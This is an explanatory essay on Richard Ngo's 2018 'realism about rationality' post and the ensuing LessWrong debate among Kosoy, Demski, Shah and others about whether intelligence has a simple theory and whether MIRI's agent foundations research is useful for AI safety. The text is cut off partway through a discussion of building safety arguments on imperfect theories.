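# Realism about rationality: Richard Ngo's 2018 essay and the dispute over theories of agency

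## The 2018 essay and the research it questioned

Realism about rationality is the belief that reasoning and intelligence have simple, precise principles, roughly as moving bodies have laws of mechanics. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, coined the name in a short September 2018 essay on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. He modelled the name on "moral realism", the view that there are moral facts. Ngo did not share the belief, but he thought it was common among the forum's "rationalists", people who try to improve their own reasoning.

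The essay bore on what AI safety researchers should work on. Some were developing the mathematics of ideal agents, hoping that a good theory of reasoning would later help them build safe machines. If intelligence has no compact theory, that approach is unlikely to succeed, and researchers should probably study the systems that engineers actually build. Ngo wrote that his scepticism about the research was closely tied to his scepticism about realism about rationality. He had largely given up this sceptical position by 2025.

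### What MIRI was looking for

Most of the research came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. MIRI called the field agent foundations. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out its agenda, the largest part of which was titled "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD). MIRI worked mainly on that part, so some people may say "agent foundations" when they mean HRAD, according to Issa Rice's wiki page *Agent foundations*.

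Soares and Fallenstein use chess to explain MIRI's ambition. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to draw the tree of every possible continuation and reason backwards from the ends. The tree is far too large for anyone to do this, but chess programs approximate the solution, and without it one could hardly explain why a given rule of thumb ought to work. MIRI wanted an equivalent solution for intelligence in general.

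Soares and Fallenstein picked out four problems on which nothing like it existed:

- Realistic world-models: how should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent?
- Decision theory: what is the best action when something else in the world copies or predicts the agent? In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, standard causal reasoning recommends defecting, although the two copies are bound to act alike and both would do better by cooperating.
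- Logical uncertainty: a person can know exactly which contraption sits inside a box and still not know where the ball will come out, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory assumes that whoever knows the machine knows the answer.
- Vingean reflection: how can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself, whose choices it cannot work out in advance?

MIRI's results by 2018 included logical induction and functional decision theory. Logical induction, from 2016, is a computable way of assigning steadily improving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Under functional decision theory, roughly, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. MIRI offered these results as aids to understanding rather than as components for an AI system. Two months after Ngo's essay, Nate Soares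 (2018) wrote in *2018 update: our new research directions* that the point was to clear up confusion about ideas such as "alignment", so that later developers could understand the problem properly. He called this "deconfusion", which means reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

How much Ngo's doubt matters depends on what one hopes research on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) will achieve. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, later found four cases for HRAD in the arguments of its supporters and critics. The first is only that it will produce some useful insights. The second is deconfusion. The third is that it will produce a theory exact enough to build at least one aligned agent from the ground up, and the fourth is that the theory will be exact enough to predict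 how any AI system will behave, including systems designed without it in mind. Only the third and fourth need a precise theory, so Ngo's doubt applies directly to them. It applies much less to deconfusion, since people can become less confused about a subject even if it can't be described with equations.

### Two models of an ideal agent

Expected utility maximisation is the standard account of rational choice. An agent assigns each possible outcome of an action a probability and a utility, which is a number for how much it prefers that outcome. It multiplies the two, adds up the products and takes the action with the highest total: EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of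 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 5 is higher than 4, the walker should take the umbrella. People often fail to choose in this way, and the philosophers who defend the theory mostly treat it as an account of how people ought to choose.

AIXI extends the recipe to an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and its environment as two programs that take turns. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI treats every program that might be generating the environment as a hypothesis. A program ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler worlds count for more. AIXI drops the programs that contradict its observations and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward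 over the rest. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments with those weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI. Hutter also designed a limited version that considers only programs of at most l bits and t steps, but it takes time of order t × 2^l, and at 300 bits 2^l exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

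MIRI's researchers had their own complaint about AIXI: it stands outside its world and acts on it through a fixed channel, like someone playing a video game. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) asked instead about agents that are smaller than their environment, part of it, and made of the same stuff. AIXI cannot represent that situation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's hypotheses include only environments that a program can generate or approximate from below. AIXI itself is not computable in this sense, so its hypotheses exclude any world containing another AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant still admired the model's clarity and wanted the same clarity about agents inside the world. MIRI and Ngo therefore agreed that AIXI did not describe a real mind, but disagreed about whether there was an equally clean theory that did.

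### Who had asked before

The question already had another name, which Ngo had not come across when he wrote. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, a MIRI report, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) defined the "intelligibility of intelligence" as the extent to which efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, rather than being a collection of special-case solutions. Their range of views ran from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who guessed that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", to the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who saw the mind as a Swiss army knife of separate adaptations. The answer mattered to them mainly for forecasting, because high intelligibility would make a sudden conceptual breakthrough with little warning more likely. It would also give people a better chance of understanding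 a powerful AI well enough to show that it is safe.

Much of their case for intelligibility comes from biology. If intelligence rests on a few general principles, evolution should be able to raise it by adding more of the same tissue. If it is a collection of separate tricks, more of the same tissue should help little, if at all. Brain size does correlate with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it cannot be very hard to reach from a flatworm-like ancestor. They also argue from computer science that general-purpose hardware works, and that a hundred lines of Python are enough to write a learning algorithm that would eventually predict any data source as well as any computable predictor.

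That algorithm needs infinite computing power, though, and Salamon and colleagues concede that it tells us little about efficient ones. They list other considerations against intelligibility. The "no free lunch" theorems show that a learner outperforms others only by being tuned to its world, which leaves open how much of human success comes from special tuning. Theorems on the limits of speeding up computation suggest that the quickest way to predict the outcome of some physical processes may be to run them. People are superb at vision and poor at long mental arithmetic, as one would expect if specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones. The records of culture and of AI contain evidence for both sides. The scientific method is a simple, general invention and Bayesian networks are also general, but potato farming and Google's PageRank are specialised. Salamon and colleagues end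 up "weakly" in favour of intelligibility.

The brain-size evidence supports their view more than MIRI's. It suggests that a simple process can produce more intelligence, and such a process can work without a theory of what it produces, as evolution did.

Daniel Dewey raised a more practical doubt in 2017. He led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, and had to judge whether to fund HRAD. Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and the existing decision theories were unsatisfying, but he could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or repair a real system. Few AI researchers advocated for the work. Open Philanthropy had also asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews gave the funder the impression that HRAD had little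 potential to reduce risk relative to other technical research. Dewey thought training systems to reason from human examples and feedback was a better option. He put the chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help at about 20% if it were more or less the only approach, and about 10% given the alternatives. He still wanted somebody to do the research, partly because hardly anyone else would.

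Soares replied that AIXI was a bad test case because it mostly combined ideas that the field already used, and that Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of useful basic theory. This is a fair point, since Dewey had looked for complete descriptions of an agent that had proved useful, and partial theories have a much better record. But it doesn't address Dewey's main worry, that a theory of ideal reasoning might exist and still use concepts too remote from a working neural network to help. Ngo had a more basic doubt about whether such a theory exists.

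### Momentum, fitness and nine ideas

Ngo compares two useful concepts, momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a short formula in more basic quantities, mass times velocity (p = mv), and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits. Ngo doesn't think this is a temporary gap in knowledge. A thick coat that helps in one climate kills in another, and a full account of fitness would have to describe more or less the whole organism, its genes and its surroundings. A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, expects intelligence to turn out more like momentum. Ngo expects it to be more like fitness, a real and useful concept that has no formula.

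He then lists nine ideas that the realist mindset makes seem natural. Two are about minds. The first is that a simple yet powerful theoretical framework describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general. Ngo doesn't count AIXI, which he regards as brute force, for the same reason that physics isn't a simple and powerful description of biology, even though it covers everything that happens in a cell. The second is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of what people can do with their minds, will very likely be an "agent", something that pursues goals, as opposed to a tool that answers questions.

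Three are about knowledge. The first is that Turing machines (the standard abstract model of a computer) and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces some data) are foundational for epistemology. AIXI's preference for simple worlds rests on both. The second is that a given body of evidence fixes an "objective" degree of belief in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. The third is that Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to humans. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners with the same prior probabilities cannot disagree on a question if their current opinions on it are common knowledge between them. People plainly do disagree, and anyone who takes the theorem as a guide to human argument will see persistent disagreement as a sign that someone is being irrational.

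The two ideas about decisions that Ngo links to realism are that there is an "ideal" decision theory, and that contradictory preferences or beliefs are really bad even when they do no visible harm. Philosophers have not settled on an ideal theory. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take just a closed box or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she expected the player to leave the second one. The player should leave the second box according to evidential decision theory, but take both according to causal decision theory. The harm from contradictory preferences is easiest to see in a "money pump", where someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap and ends up with the original item and less money. Ngo's realist objects to the contradiction even in a person who is very good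 at spotting such traps.

The remaining two are about morality. One is that morality is quite like mathematics, in that some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct. The other is that coherent extrapolated volition roughly makes sense. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. It depends on reflection reaching much the same conclusions whichever morally arbitrary details one picks along the way.

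### Ngo's reasons

Ngo says he wrote the essay mainly to explain his position and secondarily to justify it. He does not call the nine ideas false, or call the people who find them natural dogmatic. The historical record makes him optimistic about using mathematics to describe things in general. He is more pessimistic about using it to describe intelligent thought, whereas a realist would be more optimistic.

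Ngo is less confident in realism because intelligence in humans and animals is messy, as are human concepts and inferences, and so are neural networks, the closest anyone had come to copying that intelligence. He raises the objection that human minds, though messy, cope with many domains evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that some general principle is at work. He answers that an animal can also thrive in a new environment, and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a formula. His answer shows that broad competence is compatible with messiness, but not whether that competence is evidence for or against realism, and Ngo grants that taken alone it favours realism.

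He also asks how far we can extend the everyday model of people as consistent agents with beliefs and goals. The model predicts well in everyday life, but some people extend it much further, imagining a vastly smarter agent with the same beliefs and goals, or building a theory of morality on it. That might be like using Newton's physics where relativity is strictly correct, which works well apart from edge cases. Or it might be like cavemen using their intuitions about thrown rocks to reason about space. Ngo leans towards the second comparison. He gives no argument for this beyond reversing the popular metaphor of conscious reason as a rider trying to steer an elephant. If a person is mostly the elephant, and the rider mostly makes up excuses and occasionally does some useful maths, then what that person would want "on reflection" looks much less definite.

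A conversation about morality prompted the essay. Ngo had told a friend that evolution left people with a jumble of moral intuitions, so it is fine if some of them conflict. The friend answered that one might as well have the intuition that 51 is prime and adopt it as an axiom (51 is 3 × 17). Ngo thought morality was closer to taste in food, where a person may like the idea of being consistent but ignore it when their tastes are strong enough. The friend then argued that if Ngo were run on a brain many times larger, a contradiction like that would break his thinking. Ngo doubted it. He thought a much smarter agent might still be oddly modular, as humans are, so describing it as having "beliefs" would be only a rough approximation, and there might be "no canonical way" to scale him up at all.

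That last remark is, I think it is fair to say, the most consequential in the essay.

If a mind can grow in several directions, and none of them is the single right one, then the question of what a person would want if they were smarter has several answers. Studying a perfectly rational agent may then also reveal little about the imperfect agents that engineers build first. Ngo made this point central when he restated his view in 2020.

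### Do the nine ideas stand or fall together?

Ngo says only that the mindset makes the nine ideas seem natural, not that they follow from it. Someone could accept several of them while rejecting others, or the mindset itself. Soares and Fallenstein treat the reliable pursuit of a goal and the choice of a good goal as separate problems, and see no reason for a superhuman reasoner to share human motives. A reader could accept all of that and still agree with Ngo that morality resembles taste in food. The forecast that AGI will be an agent is partly about engineering and demand. It could come true because customers want software that acts for them, even if agency follows no general laws.

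It is also possible to accept one of the ideas about knowledge without the others. Kolmogorov complexity might be the right foundation for a reasoner with unlimited computing power and useless to any other. It also doesn't provide objective degrees of belief, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Genewein and colleagues note that changing the language adds at most a constant to the length, which theorists often treat as irrelevant in the limit, but that the choice may matter in practice. Two reasoners who both use Kolmogorov complexity can therefore assign different probabilities based on the same finite evidence.

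The two ideas about decision are more closely linked. Representation theorems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the main supports for expected utility, show that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Anyone who thinks rationality requires those conditions already has a good part of an ideal decision theory. That theory is still incomplete, because Newcomb's problem divides people who all maximise expected utility, and a companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), lists four standing challenges to expected utility theory: infinite value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

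Ngo's evidence also bears on some items in the list more than others. The messiness of brains is evidence against a simple description of how minds work, but it is much weaker evidence against an ideal of how minds ought to decide, just as people's poor record at maximising expected utility does not settle whether they should maximise it. The first idea matters most for choosing what to research, though the ideal decision theory and the forecast about agents also matter somewhat. Someone who gives up on Aumann's theorem and extrapolated volition has learnt almost nothing about whether logical uncertainty is worth studying. Because the list was so loose, participants in the debate could not agree on what they were disagreeing about, which is why Issa Rice's wiki page has the hedged title *Something like realism about rationality*.

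## The first replies: can messy minds have a simple theory?

Ngo's essay drew nearly 150 comments on LessWrong. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, gave the longest defense of the mindset Ngo criticized. She did not accept every one of the nine ideas he listed, but she thought the mindset behind them was mostly correct and his objections mostly wrong.

She began with fitness, Ngo's example of a useful concept without a formula. She wrote that fitness is the number of descendants an organism or gene can expect to have, so it is about as well defined as "descendant", which is normally quite precise. Biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. A particular species in its surroundings is very complicated, but biologists can still work out what kinds of evolutionary dynamics are possible and how they depend on the environment.

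Ngo replied that one could define intelligence in the same way, as expected performance on a broad range of tasks. That would measure success, but he had been asking for a model of how intelligence works. This is a good answer to the point about definitions. But Kosoy also mentioned evolutionary game theory, which does more than measure success. It shows which behaviours can persist in a population, given how each fares against the others, and it doesn't need a formula for the fitness of a whole organism. Fitness was therefore an awkward example for Ngo to use, because mathematics has helped a good deal with the study of evolution.

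Kosoy next argued that brains are messy because of the limits of biological hardware, the details of the environments they evolved in, and accident. A theory of intelligence would describe the whole space of possible minds, in which the human brain is one rather arbitrary point. She compared the brain to Africa, one continent among all those on all the planets in the universe. Nobody expects a simple equation for its coastline. The physics of planets is much simpler, and from it one can work out which continent shapes are possible and which are likely.

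Messy instances are compatible with a simple general theory, so this step of the argument is valid. But the comparison also shows that such a theory might not help with particular cases. Planetary physics doesn't help a captain avoid the rocks off Namibia, and AI developers are also worried about a few particular systems.

Ngo also wrote that most human reasoning is nothing like a mathematical proof. People link vague concepts and recognise useful patterns, and nobody was close to formalising how they do it. Kosoy thought he was confusing a thing with its representation. Mathematicians can understand a learning algorithm perfectly even though it contains no description of itself, so a mind could run on mathematical principles that never appear in its conscious thoughts. Ngo agreed, but still counted the failure to formalise ordinary reasoning as some evidence that it can't be done. Both are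 right, but the evidence is weak because people have also failed to formalise many other things shortly before someone succeeded.

### Better algorithms are often longer

Another commenter, who said the essay had caused "a crisis of faith", objected that a computer's solution to a simple mathematical problem can be just as messy as biology. The commenter wrote, "As a rule, algorithms don't get simpler as they get better." For example, the method taught in school for multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a far more complicated one about n^2.4. Neural networks likewise beat anything hand-coded at recognising handwritten digits.

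The commenter pictured intelligence as a long list of tricks. Bayesian reasoning exploits regularities that turn up in many problems, but most problems also have regularities of their own, which an algorithm must exploit to solve them in reasonable time. Combining enough of these specialized algorithms produces one that is long, hard to compress and without a simple core, and human intelligence could be like that.

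Kosoy replied that one of two things was probably true of matrix multiplication. There may be a best possible exponent (the usual conjecture was 2), reached by an algorithm that people can find and understand, with a proof that nothing beats it. Or there may be an endless series of longer and longer algorithms with lower and lower exponents, each extremely hard to find, and people should be able to prove that too. Either way, they would understand the problem in the same sense that she expected them to understand intelligence. She added that the school method is good enough for most practical purposes. If intelligence followed the second pattern, she thought human-level AI was probably a long way off, because evolution had used enormous resources on a search that engineers could not easily match.

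The reply keeps the theory simple by changing what it is about. In the second case, the theory is a simple theorem about the whole series of algorithms, which are still as long and opaque as the objector said. Someone who wants to know why the 400th algorithm works, or whether it has a flaw, learns very little from the theorem. The commenter argued similarly that machine learning can produce an algorithm that performs well but has a long description and is hard to prove anything about. Kosoy answered that computational learning theory, the mathematics of when a learner's success on its examples will carry over to new cases, does provide guarantees for such programs. She attributed the poor understanding of deep learning to the youth of the field, noting that people built cannons before Newton and engines before thermodynamics. The commenter still thought that proving things about some complex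 systems might be intractable. The exchange ended there, and nothing either of them knew in 2018 could have settled the question.

### Is rationality more basic than physics?

Kosoy had argued that a simple theory of rationality was possible, and she also thought there had to be one. She appealed to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence. It gives us reason to expect simple laws in physics, she argued, because physics is fundamental in a way that Africa is not. Rationality consists of the rules for forming correct beliefs, including beliefs about physics, so she considered it "even more" fundamental. A simple theory of it should therefore exist, however complicated its instances are.

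Ngo said this felt more like a restatement of their disagreement than an argument. Kosoy replied that she was deriving her view from a basic principle of reason, and that she couldn't tell what epistemology would look like in the world Ngo had in mind. Ngo found a counterargument hard to phrase, and eventually offered an analogy. Mathematics lets us analyse tic-tac-toe, even though it is much more complex than the game. In the same way, intelligence lets us understand physics without being simple itself.

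He apologised that this would probably not satisfy her, but he had found the weak step in her argument. Kosoy needs to show that something required for discovering things must also be simple, and she doesn't. Occam's razor helps to choose among theories that fit, but it doesn't guarantee that a short theory will fit. Another commenter, who took Ngo's side, wrote that there is surely some sense in which rationality is basic, but that it doesn't follow that "rationality has a simple core".

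Kosoy could fairly reply that mathematics is simple in the relevant sense, since the usual axioms of set theory fit on a page, even though their consequences are complicated. But then a theory of rationality could also be short to write down and very hard to get useful answers from. AIXI is arguably such a theory already, which is why Ngo refused to count it.

Others disputed whether a theory of rationality comes before physics. One commenter objected that the world is made of physics and everything else is a model of it. Kosoy answered that physics is also a model of the world, and that Occam's razor applies to models. A second dispute was about machines more powerful than any ordinary computer. Kosoy held that a theory of rationality should assume nothing stronger than a Turing machine, whatever physics turned out to permit, because a mind that is itself a computer could never fully verify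 that a box was more powerful than that. Her opponent thought that if the box passed every test the cleverest scientists could devise, they would be justified in believing it was more powerful, and that the limits of computation are partly a contingent fact about physics. If so, one of the foundations of Kosoy's theory depends on physics, the science it is supposed to precede. The opponent wasn't sure that this favoured either side of the larger debate, and it probably doesn't favour either by much.

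### The tower

Kosoy rebuilt her case from scratch when LessWrong's users reviewed the forum's posts from 2018. Thirty-nine users wrote 120 reviews, and *2018 review voting results*, the announcement of the outcome, names her among those whose reviews received the most upvotes.

This time Kosoy gave a reason why some subjects are clean and others messy. Mathematics and fundamental physics are the cleanest, and subjects get messier from chemistry through biology and psychology to economics. Each step covers a narrower set of phenomena, and the theory has to include the information that picks them out. A theory of Earth must therefore be longer than a theory of planets in general. She pictured the sciences as a tower in which each floor benefits from the ones above and below it. Scientists use mathematics on every floor, but higher up their models are less accurate or have more numbers that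 they need to measure.

Intelligence has a tower of its own. The ground floor is the abstract theory of rationality, of which AIXI is only a part. It also includes limits on computing power that don't depend on the type of computer, such as the requirement that an algorithm run in "polynomial time", meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. More exact limits do depend on the type of computer, so they go one floor up. The hardware, the agent's goals and its surroundings add further floors.

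This is a better argument than the one from Occam's razor, because it connects simplicity to how much it takes to specify the subject, which one can check. It makes a clean theory of ideal reasoning quite plausible.

Kosoy acknowledged that whether anyone needs that theory is a separate question, since aircraft designers manage without high-energy physics. She argued that the level of theory one needs depends on the danger. An engineer who fears that the wings will break needs mechanics, one who fears that the fuel will explode needs chemistry, and one who fears lightning needs meteorology and electromagnetism. In her view, the danger from AI comes from "Goodhart's curse" rather than from any particular hardware or model of computation. An agent that optimises hard for an imperfect measure of what people want will tend to find cases where the measure differs from what they want. Because this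 is a very general property of optimisation, she argued, safety requires theory at the most fundamental level. It also requires the higher levels, because the technology is built on them and because humans, with whom the AI has to be aligned, are messy.

Kosoy has shown that the general theory is relevant to the danger, but not that aligned AI is impossible without it. A danger with a general cause can still need a remedy specific to each system. Every optimiser may be prone to Goodhart's curse, but an engineer has to find out where the measure fails in a particular system, and the answer may depend on the training data or on a quirk of the network.

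### Birds, cars and ciphers

In the original exchange, Ngo accepted that computational learning theory was evidence for realism, but doubted that it would help much as people built smarter agents. As far as he knew, it had not played an important part in the success of deep learning. Kosoy thought it had played a minor part. For example, Q-learning, a method for learning by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action, has theoretical guarantees, and deep Q-learning adapts it to neural networks.

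Ngo compared learning theory to the mathematics of evolution, which is certainly true but doesn't help anyone build better birds. An abstract theory of evolution might show that species evolve faster when there are predators, or that sexual reproduction speeds up adaptation to new environments. The equivalent lessons about intelligence would be that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them, and that agents with more computing power do better in unfamiliar surroundings. Neither lesson is much use for making an AI safe.

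By this point Ngo grants, for the sake of argument, that a theory of intelligence could exist, but says it would be too general to be useful. Issa Rice's wiki later separated people who doubt that there is a mathematical theory to be found from people who doubt that it would help to align AI, and tentatively placed Ngo in the first group. That placement fits his essay better than it fits this exchange.

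Kosoy "emphatically" disagreed. Birds were a confusing example, because improving a bird means modifying an existing system that is complicated and badly designed. Someone making a birdlike machine from scratch might well need a theory of self-replicating machines. (A commenter elsewhere in the discussion made a related point: engineers can build aircraft that outfly any bird, and are simpler and more reliable, without understanding most of what goes on inside a bird.) Kosoy thought cars were a clearer example. Car designers rely on mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics, and trial and error would work much worse, especially if the car explodes too rarely for affordable testing to reveal the problem. Theory is at least as necessary for building a gravitational wave detector, which is far more complex than a car.

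Her best example was cryptography. She argued that it resembles AI safety because the designer must defend against something that will exploit any weakness. In cryptography this is an outside attacker, and in AI safety it is perverse incentives or parts of the AI itself. People had used ciphers since ancient times, but in the 1930s there was almost no theory of them. Claude Shannon then provided one that ignored the limits of computing power. In the 1960s, a sceptic could have called the subject too messy for theory to be of practical use, but cryptographers later showed that the security of many different protocols depends on a small number of connected mathematical conjectures. They could not prove the conjectures, but they had a lot of evidence for some of them, which also gave them confidence in the protocols that relied on those. Kosoy hoped for something similar in AI, where practical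 algorithms would be safe provided that a few well-studied conjectures were true.

The example seriously weakens Ngo's position, because he had argued partly from the present state of things, in which minds are messy and theory has contributed little to deep learning, and cryptography once looked much the same. It is weaker evidence that deep learning will develop as cryptography did. A cryptographer writes the protocol and can choose one that the theorems cover, whereas deep learning engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure and get whatever network the training finds. Kosoy allowed for this with a more modest hope that people would at least devise provably safe but impractical learning methods, and that these would inspire complex ones about which nobody could prove anything directly. But few people would trust a cipher if the only evidence for its security was that a secure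 one had inspired it.

### Conflicting values

The two also argued about human goals, which Ngo thought too jumbled to extrapolate. Kosoy distinguished what people are like from what goal they should give to a powerful AI. If there is no fact about whether people prefer A or B, Kosoy argued, it doesn't matter morally which one the AI chooses, so people need to specify human goals only as precisely as those goals are defined. Kosoy also argued that a person with contradictory intuitions still has to act when facing a real choice between them, and any answer in effect replaces the contradiction with a consistent system.

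The last step doesn't follow, because someone can act on one intuition on Monday and the other on Tuesday without acquiring a system. Ngo instead suspected that human goals are much less well defined than they seem, even on questions that everyone considers important. One of his examples was the "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. People's responses to it depend on how it is framed. Kosoy answered that framing would matter less after long reflection, and that anyone able to optimise the world for any goal would have to pick one anyway. Ngo doubted that maximising any goal would actually satisfy people. By this point both were relying on intuitions, and Ngo left a fuller answer for a later post.

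### Which science is intelligence like?

Villiam, another LessWrong user, defended realism with a story about astronomy. Centuries ago, one group insists that the planets must follow a simple mathematical rule and starts measuring circles, because the circle is the simplest shape. A second group replies that nature is always more complicated than that and no simple model will ever work. The first group is wrong about circles, but the people who eventually find the right answer will be its "spiritual descendants", because the second group "has no energy to move forward".

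Ngo agreed about the planets, but asked Villiam to imagine the same argument among sociologists who want to know what makes people happy, or venture capitalists who want to know why startups succeed. In those fields, the second group has plenty of the energy that biologists and inventors have, and makes progress by experiment. The first group may spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. Ngo added that choosing an analogy from physics was itself a very good example of rationality realism. Another commenter gave an example from shopping. A well-known experiment with jam seemed to show that too much choice puts customers off, but supermarkets run thousands of their own trials and find that the effect depends on the product, the shop and the time of year.

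Ngo and Villiam each chose a science that suited his argument, and neither gave a reason to think that a theory of intelligence would resemble it. Ngo did say that planetary motion is relatively easy to formalise, but, as another commenter pointed out, nobody could have known that beforehand. Villiam's story is still useful as advice to keep a simple model until there are enough data to build a better one. The real history only partly supports that advice. Kepler gave up circles for ellipses after years of struggling with Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, so the believers in simple rules also needed someone willing to just observe the planets.

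### Demski's comment

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, wrote a short comment that was more awkward for Ngo than any of the analogies. He thought rationality realism might well be the crux for many people, but not for him. He did not believe in a "true rationality" out there in the world, a true decision theory, or even a true notion of intelligence. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about something after giving up those ideas, and because AI safety seemed "fairly hopeless" to him while people were so confused about what they describe with words like "agency". He also quoted Ngo's own optimism about using maths to describe things.

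Demski shared much of Ngo's doubt about realism but did the research anyway, so the research depends less on believing in realism than Ngo had thought. Demski's reason was what MIRI called deconfusion. Kosoy's examples happen to show a weakness in it, because people built working engines before thermodynamics, while they were still badly confused about heat. Some of their boilers also blew up, and how much that matters for AI depends on whether its builders will get to try again after a failure.

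## The 2020 review: what the two sides disagreed about

Demski was blunter about the essay when LessWrong's users reviewed the posts of 2018. People valued the essay mainly because it seemed to have found a common crux in AI safety. Demski repeated that it wasn't his crux and added that others who thought it was theirs were probably mistaken. He thought the essay described a straw man and had quite possibly made the discussion worse.

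On Ngo's test, though, Demski agreed with him that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and he thought MIRI did too. He didn't see why this should put anyone off the research, since evolutionary biologists study fitness without much caring how real the abstraction is. He compared MIRI to someone telling biologists that they should want to invent the theory of evolution to explain why animals are so similar, and the critics to someone telling biologists that they didn't need to know about evolution.

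Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, thought the critics had a better case than that. He argued by analogy that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work may be fascinated by what makes animals evolutionarily fit, but will learn more by giving an animal an antidepressant and seeing what happens.

### What MIRI would have to believe

Shah listed three claims that MIRI seemed unusually confident about: that people can learn more about ideal agents than they already know, that this will let them build AI systems they understand better than current ones, and that it will happen in time to affect real systems. He agreed with the first, somewhat agreed with the second, and disagreed with the third. The best argument he could find for MIRI's position was realism about rationality, because a true understanding of rationality might improve AI systems in many ways at once.

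Demski turned out to be pessimistic about the timing as well. He did the research anyway because he was even more pessimistic about safety without it, and because he thought it was where he could contribute most. (MIRI itself later moved away from agent foundations because it doubted that results would come in time, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes.)

The two men therefore disagreed largely about how bad things looked without a theory. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, Shah gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those worried about the long-term future did nothing more. He expected AI to improve gradually and researchers to fix problems as they came up. He also believed less than MIRI in crisp formalisations of intelligence, so realism played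 some part in the disagreement. But a person with his outlook also needs a stronger reason to take up a slow theoretical project than someone who thinks the alternatives are hopeless.

### Abstractions that leak

Shah then restated the disagreement without the word "realism". People build complicated things in layers, and someone working on one layer can mostly ignore the layers below. A programmer can write x + y in Python without thinking about how the machine stores numbers, but in C they have to remember that the sum may "overflow" if it is too large for the space available. Programmers call an abstraction "leaky" if its users must remember exceptions like this. One person can cope with a few leaks, but members of a large group can't keep explaining every caveat to one another. Shah concluded that people can build many layers only on abstractions whose predictions are extremely precise.

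To take invented numbers, if four layers each hold with probability 0.9, independently of one another, all four hold with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If forty independent layers each hold with probability 0.999, all forty hold with probability of about 0.96.

Shah thought that less precise theories support things "one level above" them, but hardly ever two. The theory of evolution explains in one step why antibiotics become less effective when overused: the resistant bacteria survive and multiply. Nobody could explain a search engine in one step from logic gates, though engineers needed logic gates to build it. Shah argued that advanced AI is at least two steps from MIRI's work, because MIRI's theory would have to change how people do machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce a safe AI. He admitted that these steps aren't exactly layers of abstraction, and he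 was only weakly confident in the argument. He was hopeful about conceptual work on the safety of machine learning, which is also imprecise, because it is already about the systems in question and so needs only one step.

He conceded, based on the antibiotics example, that an imprecise theory is more valuable when people have to get everything right the first time. People would probably have discovered the danger of overuse without knowing about evolution, but later and after more deaths.

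Shah now said the crux was whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to build hierarchies of abstraction on. He guessed that there isn't, and supposed that Demski would guess that there is. Demski agreed that this was the crux, which is odd because he had started by saying that it mattered little how formal the theory could be. A note on Issa Rice's wiki suggests that Shah's argument may also need the claim that even a precise theory may be hard to apply to AI systems that people built without using it, in which case precision is only part of the crux.

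### Building on imperfect theories

Demski had a different account of how people become confident that a system is safe. In computer security, designers don't usually have an exact model of the attacker, and a system that relies on such a model is less likely to be secure. Designers look for an argument that depends on a few very likely assumptions. If three independent assumptions each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all three are true is about 0.97.

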